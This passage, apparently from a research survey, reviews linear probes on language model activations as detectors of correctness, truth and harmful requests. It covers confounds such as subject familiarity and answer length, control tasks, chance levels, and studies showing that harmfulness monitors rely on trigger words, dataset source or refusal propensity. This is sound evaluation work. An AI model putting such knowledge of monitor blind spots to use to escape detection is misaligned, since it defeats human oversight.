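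Text-only baselines come close to the probe in some experiments but not in others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares correctness probes with the best of four baselines. These used the question's words, its length and other simple features, its subject area, and in one case an annotator's category for its expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B and a new 784-question benchmark called ConfabQA, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, a difference that could easily be noise. On Llama 3.2 3B, the probe beat the best baseline by 21 to 25 points on PopQA and TriviaQA.

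Llama's probe also transferred among the three datasets, keeping 81% of its advantage over a classifier that always guesses the more common label. Transfer collapsed for Qwen and Gemma 2 2B. Kazei notes that Llama's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, which may have given it a clearer internal signal of whether it can answer correctly. But the probe kept 83% of its advantage when Kazei left refusals out of the evaluation, so it wasn't mainly detecting that Llama was about to refuse.

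These results make it unlikely that topic and format fully explain the findings for Llama. They don't rule out the subject's familiarity as an explanation, because a classifier that uses only words can't detect how famous a person is if the name never appeared in its training questions. This matters especially for PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects.

### How familiar the subject is

Models make more mistakes about subjects that rarely appear in their training data. A probe could therefore predict correctness on many question-answering datasets by detecting whether the model recognises the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether probes can do more than this. They turned 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, into prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and sorted Llama-3-8B's completions into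 three categories:

- Factual associations are correct answers. There were 3,506 of them.
- Associated hallucinations are wrong answers that depend on a strong link to the subject. The model might name Chicago as Obama's birthplace because the two often appear together in its training data. There were 1,406.
- Unassociated hallucinations are wrong answers without such a link, such as a guess of "Portland" for the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston. There were 7,381.

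The researchers separated the two kinds of error by blocking attention to the subject's name. Attention is the mechanism that lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens. Blocking it prevents what the model has retrieved about Obama from reaching the last token, where the model produces its answer. They then measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

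JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M),

where P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking and M is their average. The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

Cheang and colleagues classified a wrong answer as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Associated hallucinations therefore depend on the subject's name more strongly than the average correct answer does. The unassociated category is broader than its name suggests, since it includes errors that depend on the name only slightly less than the average correct answer does.

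The categories correspond closely to the subject's popularity, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular of three groups, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%.

Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to distinguish correct answers from one type of error at a time. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

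| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views did almost as well as the probes on unassociated errors, though they contain no information about the model. On associated errors, page views were useless and the probes were only somewhat better than chance. The pattern was the same for Mistral.

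Some of this contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the categories. They selected associated errors for strong dependence on the subject, which correct answers often share, so a detector that measures this dependence was bound to do poorly on them. But the definition can't fully explain the low scores. Each probe trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 associated errors and could have used any other difference between them, so it should have found a strong linear signal of truth if the activations it read contained one. The researchers also disrupted parts of the model's processing that they had not used to define the categories, and this affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways.

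They conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. That fits their data well, but the probe on the last token still scored 0.69 on associated errors, so the activations may contain a weak signal of correctness besides familiarity. The study also used only short factual prompts and two models of seven to eight billion parameters.

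An overall score could hide this problem, because only 16% of Llama's errors in the dataset were associated ones. A single probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones would have an overall AUROC of 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69, or about 0.89. It could score about as well on another dataset because most errors there also concern obscure subjects. That transfer would show little about how the probe handles mistakes on familiar subjects.

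Whether familiarity is a confound depends on what researchers say the probe measures. Familiarity is a reasonable part of a score for whether a model knows about a subject, but not of a score for whether its answer is true. A monitor based on familiarity would do worst on popular subjects, which people probably ask about most often. Associated errors were also harder to prevent. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. The same training with associated errors produced a refusal rate of only 33%.

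More capable models also make errors that seem to come from strong associations. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. When asked for just the name, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. For many of these errors, the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues didn't use probes, so it is unknown whether activations would reveal such errors in these models.

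### Transfer to mathematics and long answers

Correctness probes that rely only on these confounds should fail where the confounds are absent. The best evidence that correctness probes don't always fail there comes from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). Obeso and colleagues had models write long, detailed answers, and used Claude with web search to label each name, date, citation or similar item as supported or not. They trained linear probes to give high scores to tokens in the unsupported items, and included some short answers to trivia questions in the training data.

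The researchers then tested the probes on 500 mathematics problems, labelled by whether the model's final answer was correct. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.845 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.864 on Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy, which requires ten extra solutions to each problem, scored 0.852 and 0.793.

The familiarity of people and places can't easily explain this result, since mathematics problems rarely depend on them, and the topics and formats of trivia questions are also unlikely explanations. The difficulty of the problem could still explain it, since difficulty may be apparent from the wording. A classifier trained on the problem text, like Seo and colleagues' encoder, would show how much difficulty contributes.

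Length could also explain this, because Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. Suppose every token has an independent 0.1% chance of a high score, whether or not the solution is correct. A 200-token solution would then have an 18% chance of containing at least one high-scoring token, and a 600-token solution would have a 45% chance. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, they would tend to score higher even if the probe had learned nothing about mathematics.

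There is some evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. Obeso and colleagues also scored solutions by the highest perplexity or entropy of any token. Those scores should benefit from length in the same way, but they reached only 0.69 to 0.78. This check is indirect, though, and comparing solutions of similar length, as *Grounding Probes* did with responses, would be more convincing.

Length, topic and question format are less useful for telling true details from false ones within one long answer, because the details all share the same question and overall answer length. The probes did well on long answers, with AUROCs of 0.856 and 0.873 on medical questions that weren't in the training data. But those figures also compare details across different answers, so length, topic and question format could still have helped.

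Obeso and colleagues also found that probes trained only on long answers did almost as well on trivia as probes trained on trivia, with a gap of less than 0.05. Probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers, however many training examples they had. This may be because trivia probes rely partly on features of the question, which help little in finding false details in a long answer. Obeso and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

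In another experiment, Obeso and colleagues tested one model's probes on answers written by a different model. The probes, which also involved small changes to their model's weights, usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of their scores on their own model's answers. The researchers infer that the probes mostly capture general features of factuality. The probes could equally well be capturing features of the text that any model could recognise, such as very specific details about obscure subjects. The result does make it unlikely that the probes depend mainly on the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer.

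Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, tested a similar change from short to long answers. They trained probes on seven benchmarks of short-answer, yes/no and multiple-choice questions, then tested them on individual claims from longer texts about subjects such as people, films and cities. Some probes were still useful for telling which claims were correct. But performance was modest and varied by model and subject area, with some combinations close to chance. On Gemma and Llama, simpler scores that needed no training were often as good or better.

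Probes that used raw activations were among the best on the benchmarks they were trained on, but lost much of that advantage on others. Probes that used more compressed summaries, such as the probabilities of the most likely next tokens or how much the activations vary, kept more of their performance. Srey and colleagues suggest that raw activations contain task-specific features that hinder generalisation.

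The successes in this study can't depend on recognising a question as yes/no or multiple-choice, because the test claims had no such format. Answer length is also a less likely explanation, because a claim from a longer text has no obvious counterpart to the length of a short answer. Familiarity with the subject remains a plausible explanation, since every text was about a named subject and a model probably makes more false claims about an obscure film than about a famous one.

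The two studies therefore exclude different confounds. Familiarity is unlikely to explain the mathematics result but could plausibly explain the result on long texts, while the reverse is true of length. The exclusions can't simply be combined, because the studies used different probes, and even a single probe may rely on familiarity in one setting and length in another. A more direct test would run Obeso and colleagues' probes on the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues collected, where the subjects are familiar and page views don't help identify the hallucinations. Comparing only answers of similar length would also rule out length as an explanation.

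## Control tasks and chance levels for transfer

Probes that have learned nothing about the target property often have AUROCs above 0.5, so we can conclude little from a good result until we know how high such probes score. The best-known way to measure this comes from research on grammar.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's accuracy comes from grammatical information in a model's activations or from the probe learning the task itself. They studied part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, using activations from ELMo, an early language model.

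For the control task, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags with roughly the same frequencies. If "run" was assigned "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence, whatever its role. They then trained a probe of the same design on these labels and tested it on new sentences. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word from its activation and remembering that word's tag. It can only guess the tags of words that never appeared in training.

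Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results in percentage points for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags, and it could memorise random tags almost as well as it learned real ones. Its accuracy on real tags therefore shows little about how ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the network reduced its ability to memorise but barely lowered its accuracy on real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, mostly didn't help.

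In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a control task revealed an error. Neural-network probes for the colour of an object had the right answer among their ten best guesses in 82% to 88% of cases, on six versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Probes trained on control labels did better, at 88% to 99%. There were only about eight colours, so ten guesses were probably too many for the measure to mean much.

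### Untrained models and description length

Another check is to probe a model that hasn't been trained. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, which still mixes in information from neighbouring words. A linear probe on its activations tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. So the probe's high accuracy on ELMo doesn't show that ELMo learned to use context for tagging. Selectivity differed more. It was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, because individual words were harder to identify from ELMo's activations.

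Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits a small first block of labels uncompressed. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label predicted with 90% confidence takes 0.15 bits and one predicted with 50% confidence takes 1. If a simple pattern links activations to labels, the probe learns it early and the whole message is shorter than it would be for random tags, which take many examples to memorise.

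On ELMo's word vectors, before any processing of context, a neural-network probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). This makes sense because a word has the same vector and the same random tag in every sentence, while its real tag may change. Description length ranked the two tasks more sensibly, at 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. It also showed a wider gap between trained and untrained models. In a separate tagging experiment, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the word vectors, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

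Not everyone accepts the reasoning behind selectivity. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that if probing is meant to measure information, there is no difference between a probe learning a task and the activations encoding it, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. Instead of randomising the labels, they simplify the input. They measure how much more information the full activation R holds about the label T than a reduced version c(R), such as the identity of the word alone:

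gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

For part-of-speech tags, the language model BERT showed a gain over such a control in only five of eleven languages.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy depends only on the probe. Its own method reached 74% on random tags, although another test in the paper suggested that the method could learn little by itself. Hewitt and Liang's results support this doubt, since the same kind of linear probe had a control accuracy of about 76% on the untrained network, 71% on ELMo's first layer and 65% on its second. Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily the activations reveal which word they belong to.

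### What selectivity leaves open

High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeded by memorising arbitrary labels, but it doesn't rule out a confound that is present in the activations. For example, the earlier probe that detects only familiar phrasing agrees with truth on 90% of statements. If every statement in the control task has its own random label, no probe can be expected to beat 50% on new statements. The probe therefore has a selectivity of 40 points even though it doesn't track truth.

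That example also shows why the method doesn't carry over directly to truth probes. Hewitt and Liang's control task can detect memorisation because the same words recur in the test sentences. For a set of statements about cities, the equivalent would be to give each city a random label and test on new statements about the same cities. But good transfer to another topic already rules out mere memorisation. A transfer study instead needs a control that measures the effect of confounds and of the test set itself.

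Researchers can design a control for a specific confound if they identify it in advance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could partly predict success from position alone. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations at the same position. These probes could still learn that early positions succeed more often, but nothing else about success. The probes trained on unshuffled labels outperformed the controls in all 50 cases, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

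The same idea could work for truth probes, though this is a proposal. In the phrasing example, a researcher would shuffle the truth labels separately among the statements with familiar phrasing and among those without it. Since 45 of every 50 statements with familiar phrasing are true, 45 of every 50 would still be labeled "true" after the shuffle. A control probe trained on these labels would learn to classify by phrasing and would score 0.9 on other datasets with the same confound. A probe trained on the real labels that also used only phrasing would beat an ordinary shuffled control by 0.4 but would not beat this one.

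### Chance levels for a transferred probe

The simplest control for transfer is to shuffle the training labels, retrain the probe, score it on the unchanged test set, and repeat this many times. If the original probe's score falls within the range of these scores, there is no good evidence that its training labels helped it.

Shuffling the test labels instead tests a much weaker claim, that the probe's direction has some relation to the labels, which is true of many directions. Suppose the activations vary equally along ten dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the means of the positive and negative test examples are 4 apart. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.32 with the line between the means, so it separates the groups by about 1.3 standard deviations. Its AUROC is about 0.81 if it points the right way and 0.19 if it points the other way. With 200 such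 dimensions, the 0.81 would fall to 0.58.

Real activations vary mostly along a small number of dimensions, and random directions should reflect this. Researchers can draw them from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, points out that these directions test whether any typical direction would produce the effect, while shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure would produce it by itself.

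Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, ran both controls on a transferred probe meant to detect conflict between a text and the model's own knowledge, not truth. Qwen2.5-7B had to split biographies containing an altered year into claims, and it sometimes restored the original year. The probe, trained on a question-answering dataset with swapped answers, distinguished 108 claims with the original year from 62 with the altered year, with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer.

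For a test set of that size, the textbook formula for chance gives a 95% range of 0.41 to 0.59, but the actual range for random directions at that layer was 0.09 to 0.91. These directions favoured no dimension over another, and the scores of directions that followed the covariance of the claims generally varied even more. A test that shuffled the labels of the claims gave p = 0.0005, the lowest value it could produce, although most of the probe's scores at other layers were no better than those of random directions.

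After a correction for testing 21 layers, only the last layer beat the random directions, and only for two of the three ways of drawing them. It did not beat directions that followed the covariance of the claims, which is a severe test because the difference between the two groups of claims contributes to that covariance. The corrected comparison with shuffled training labels was uninformative because Yen used only 100 shuffles. The smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or about 0.21 after multiplying by 21. Reaching 0.05 would have required more than 400 shuffles.

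Two of the layers had strongly inverted AUROCs, 0.18 and 0.22, but both were within the range for random directions. An inversion may therefore mean only that the probe's direction happens to line up, in reverse, with some large difference between the test groups, not that the probe learned something whose relation to the label reversed. High scores can also arise by chance, as they did for random directions on the Liars' Bench denials.

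Neither control can rule out a confound shared by the training and test data, because a probe that tracks the confound will beat both controls. A more direct comparison is to train a second probe on the suspected confound and score it on the same transfer sets. If a probe for familiar phrasing scores 0.88 where the truth probe scores 0.90, the truth probe's success is little evidence that it tracks truth. If the phrasing probe scores 0.55 but detects phrasing well, phrasing is a much less likely explanation. The phrasing probe's training data must also not let it learn truth by accident. Marks and Tegmark met this condition by training their text-probability probe on text that made no factual claims.

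Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, combined all these comparisons, but did not match the random directions to the covariance. The suspected confound was whether the model would judge its own answer correct. Lu fitted one direction to correctness and one to self-judgement, on four models with up to 14 billion parameters, and transferred both between mathematics and questions about films. The test used only answers where correctness and self-judgement disagreed. The correctness direction ranked correct answers above wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44, below the chance level of 0.5. The self-judgement direction, scored against the same labels, had AUROCs of 0.07 to 0.43, so the two behaved much alike. In all eight transfers, the tendency to track self-judgement rather than correctness was stronger than 100 label shuffles or 100 pairs of random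 directions would explain.

Applying these comparisons to every cell of a large transfer table, such as the one Ying and colleagues made for truth and lying, is still a proposal. It would mostly require extra computation on already stored activations.

### Picking the best of many probes

Selection also raises the score that chance can produce. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, its AUROC on n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples has a standard error of

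√((n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12 n₁n₀)).

With 100 examples of each kind, the standard deviation of a chance-level probe's AUROC is √(201/120,000), or about 0.041, so a single such probe rarely scores above 0.58. If a researcher trains 80 of them, one for each layer of a large model, and reports the best, the expected score is higher. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 0.5 + 2.43 × 0.041, or about 0.60. With only 27 examples of each kind, the best would score about 0.69.

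Picking the best result from a transfer table has the same effect. Ten datasets give 90 pairs of different training and test sets, and the highest of 90 independent chance results would also be about 0.60.

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so testing 80 layers gives fewer than 80 independent chances of a high score by luck. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, estimated that the layers in each of 15 models were equivalent to between 4 and 44.5 independent layers. With 100 examples of each kind, the highest AUROC expected by chance would then be between 0.54 and 0.59. Choosing the best layer can't explain an AUROC of 0.95, but it could explain many weak transfer results.

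The problem is much worse if random directions vary as widely as they did in Yen's data. A 95% range of 0.09 to 0.91 corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.2, so the best of ten independent directions would score about 0.8. A researcher has to repeat the whole selection for every shuffled or random direction, taking the best layer each time, to get a fair chance level.

Noël ran random controls for directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Each direction was an average difference between paired prompts, and Noël made the controls by randomly swapping the prompts within pairs. The published score was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. On four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the controls' average scores were between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190 and the controls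 averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt format.

Researchers can also inflate their results by picking the prompt that scores best. When Noël built directions from 36 pairs of prompt wordings, the score rose with model size for 21 pairs and fell for 15. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the layer and prompt on some datasets and reporting transfer to others. They can also decide in advance to average over a range of layers, as Lu did with the layers between 40% and 80% of the way through each model.

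## Harmfulness probes compared with text classifiers and with refusals

A probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones without tracking harmfulness. It might rely on the wording of the request, which a text-only classifier could use just as well. It might also detect that the model is about to refuse, since developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests.

### Near-perfect probes that miss new datasets

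*False Sense of Security* tested probes on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Its main probes were support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. The input to these probes was the last token's activations at the last layer. Accuracy was consistently above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, one malicious and one benign.

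The researchers then trained probes on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, together with one of two malicious datasets, and tested them on three other datasets. The table gives the range of accuracy, in percent, across the seven models.

| Malicious training set | Same datasets | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
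| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

They also trained a text-only baseline, a naive Bayes classifier, which classifies a text by how often its words and short word sequences appear in each class. Within datasets it was 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%. Words alone are therefore almost enough to separate these collections, so the probes' 98% accuracy is weak evidence that they detect anything more.

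In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless but kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these rewrites as malicious. When GPT-4o then changed the sentence patterns of the harmless AdvBench and HarmBench rewrites, the probes flagged at most 17%. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest test suite, which contain alarming words, as in a question about killing a Python process.

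*False Sense of Security* concludes that the probes had learned sentence patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness. The models themselves seem to have the relevant information, since three of them correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when asked directly.

### Thresholds, rankings and sentence patterns

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious requests, so accuracy on them is the share that scores above the threshold. It doesn't show how the probe ranks those requests against harmless ones. For example, the Gemma-3-27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged none of the HarmBench requests and 10.2% of the Dolly prompts. The HarmBench requests could all have scored just below the threshold and above the 89.8% of Dolly prompts the probe didn't flag, which would give an AUROC of 0.898. They could also have scored below every Dolly prompt,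 which would give an AUROC of 0.

A misplaced threshold can't be the whole problem, though. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench requests. If both sets of scores had the same bell-shaped spread and the harmful requests scored higher on average, every threshold would flag a larger share of the harmful requests. So either the averages were reversed or some harmless prompts had unusually high scores.

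Sentence form could explain this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, and Dolly contains both. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would miss the harmful prompts in HarmBench and flag many of the questions in Dolly. The study didn't test this explanation.

Broader training data seem to help. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), last-token probes on three models caught 96% to 100% of HarmBench prompts and over 99% of AdvBench prompts, although neither dataset was in their training data. These test sets also contain only harmful prompts, so a low threshold could account for part of the high detection rates.

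David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, measured how well probes ranked malicious prompts above benign ones, instead of accuracy. They trained probes on all but one of 13 datasets, then tested them on the malicious prompts from the omitted dataset and a common pool of benign prompts. On models from three families, AUROCs were 0.81 to 0.89 for HarmBench and 0.98 to 0.99 for AdvBench. The HarmBench ranking was far better than the earlier accuracies would suggest, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts, the probes caught only 17% to 31% of HarmBench prompts.

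The choice of layer doesn't seem to explain the collapse. *False Sense of Security* also tried the first and middle layers of three models, and accuracy on AdvBench stayed between 23% and 46%. The prompt's instructions may matter more. After each request, David and Fomin added an instruction to classify it as malicious or benign, which raised the average AUROC on unseen datasets by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B. An instruction to classify it as "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, raised it by 3.6 points, while an instruction to read the message carefully didn't help. Gains were similar on a Gemma model but small on a Qwen one. Part of a transfer failure can therefore come from reading the activations when the prompt doesn't ask the model to classify the request.

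The experiment with harmless rewrites is better evidence of a confound, but it doesn't show that the probes ignored harm. Suppose the score is again T + αN, where T is now harm and N is the sentence pattern of the malicious dataset. Malicious training prompts score 1 + α and benign ones score 0, so a threshold halfway between them is (1 + α)/2. A harmless rewrite keeps the pattern and scores α, which exceeds the threshold only if α is greater than 1. Noise aside, a probe that classifies the rewrites as malicious therefore gives more weight to the pattern than to harm. But each harmful original would still score higher than its rewrite, because harm adds 1 to its score.

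Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, found a similar result with pairs of harmful and harmless requests matched for topic and phrasing. Probes trained on broad data had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on data of the same kind, but 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 matched pairs. At their original thresholds, they flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

The rewrites in *False Sense of Security* may also have been odd English. The researchers told GPT-4o to use words that sounded or looked like the originals, and suggested replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes". The later rewording may have removed this oddness as well as the sentence pattern, so the probes' recovery doesn't isolate the effect of the pattern.

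### Text-only baselines on harder prompts

Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier is more informative when the label can't easily be predicted from the words in the prompt. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on these prompts for four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them only on kinds of prompt absent from training. The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters, reached 0.73.

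The probes' advantage over the text-only classifier shrank on OR-Bench, where the harmless prompts also sound harmful but other authors wrote them by a different method. The probes trained on XSTest scored 0.67 to 0.84 there, and the text-only classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming ones, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm, which seems right because they flagged harmless prompts that sound dangerous far more often than ordinary instructions.

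Tsatsos's data also show that a threshold can fail on a new dataset even when the ranking still works. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

The choice of harmless prompts can change the conclusion of a transfer study. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained a harmfulness probe on English prompts and tested it in nine other languages. With ordinary instructions as the harmless examples, AUROC stayed above 0.98 even in Amharic and Swahili. With harmless prompts from XSTest that resembled harmful ones, transfer collapsed in the same languages, and the drop was larger for languages with less training text. The probe may have transferred a signal of dangerous topics, which is enough to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions but not from harmless prompts that resemble them.

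### Recognising the source of a prompt

*When Benchmarks Lie* trained probes on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and ordinary emails and questions. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones, so any feature that identified one of these 11 datasets also predicted the label.

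The study compared ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, with a test that leaves one dataset out of training:

| Model | All datasets in training | Tested dataset left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The AUROCs in the last column pool the scores of separate probes, each trained with a different dataset held out. If one probe's scores tend to be higher than another's, the pooled AUROC can fall even when each probe ranks its own held-out prompts well. But accuracy also fell on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so datasets with only one kind can't explain the whole gap.

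Another classifier predicted which dataset each prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy using Llama's activations, and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of mostly inactive features. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. So information that identifies the dataset was readily available to a harmfulness probe.

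That doesn't show that the probes used it. *When Benchmarks Lie* found 14 autoencoder features whose weight in a harmfulness classifier depended heavily on particular datasets. Removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated, so the paper doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

A more direct check is to apply a harmfulness probe to two collections of prompts that are both harmless. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) did this with two linear probes on Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model. The probe at an early layer separated the two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866, but separated harmful from harmless prompts within a single benchmark with an AUROC of only 0.643. The probe at a middle layer scored 0.792 on the first comparison and 0.933 on the second. The early probe therefore responded more to the source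 or topic of a prompt than to harm. The middle probe was much better at detecting harm, but it still failed a discriminant test in Campbell and Fiske's sense, because its score changed considerably between two collections that were both harmless.

### Refusal as a confound

How many harmful requests a probe detects depends on the token it reads as well as the layer. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 43% of HarmBench requests when it read the last token of the user's message, and 65% when it read the last token before the model's reply. At that later token, the activations may already reflect whether the model will refuse.

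A monitor that detects refusals is least useful when the model is willing to help with something harmful. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared seven monitors, four that used only text and three that used the model's activations, on 647 harmful requests. Their thresholds were set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. All seven caught requests that the model refused more often than those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Most still had AUROCs above 0.85, so the usual measure did not show this difference.

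The text monitors had no access to the model's activations, so they can't have been detecting its refusal decision. Karne attributes the overlap to explicit wording, which makes the monitors rate a request as more harmful and the model more likely to refuse it. A probe's correlation with refusal therefore doesn't by itself show that the probe detects the refusal decision.

Refusal can't be the only signal that probes detect either. Tsatsos's probes worked on base models, which have not had the chat training that teaches refusal. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) linearly separated harmful from harmless requests in 12 models, including some from which developers had removed the tendency to refuse.

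### A judgment of the request or a plan to refuse

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, designed a test to tell the two signals apart. They compared 38 readers (ways of turning activations into a harm score) on 15 chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. Some readers were linear probes or small neural networks. Others used Latent Guard, which scores a prompt by how much closer its activations are to the average for harmful examples than to the average for harmless ones.

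A chat model receives each request inside a fixed template, so a few template tokens come between the end of the request and the reply. Half the probes used the last token of the request, and the other half used the last template token. Zhao and colleagues had earlier reported, based partly on causal experiments, that models represent harmfulness at the last request token and refusal at the last template token.

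Mishra and colleagues write a reader's score for request x as

s(x) = aJ(x) + bP(x) + noise,

where J is the model's judgment of the request and P is its propensity to refuse. If b dominates, the reader can't catch a harmful request that the model is fully willing to answer, and it flags harmless requests that the model refuses. A harm label can't separate the two parts, because models mostly refuse what is harmful.

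The researchers therefore used requests on which models disagree. Take two models, A and B, and only the requests that exactly one of them refused. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's score ranks the requests A refused above those it answered, and let π_BA be the same for B's score and B's refusals. The disagreement statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

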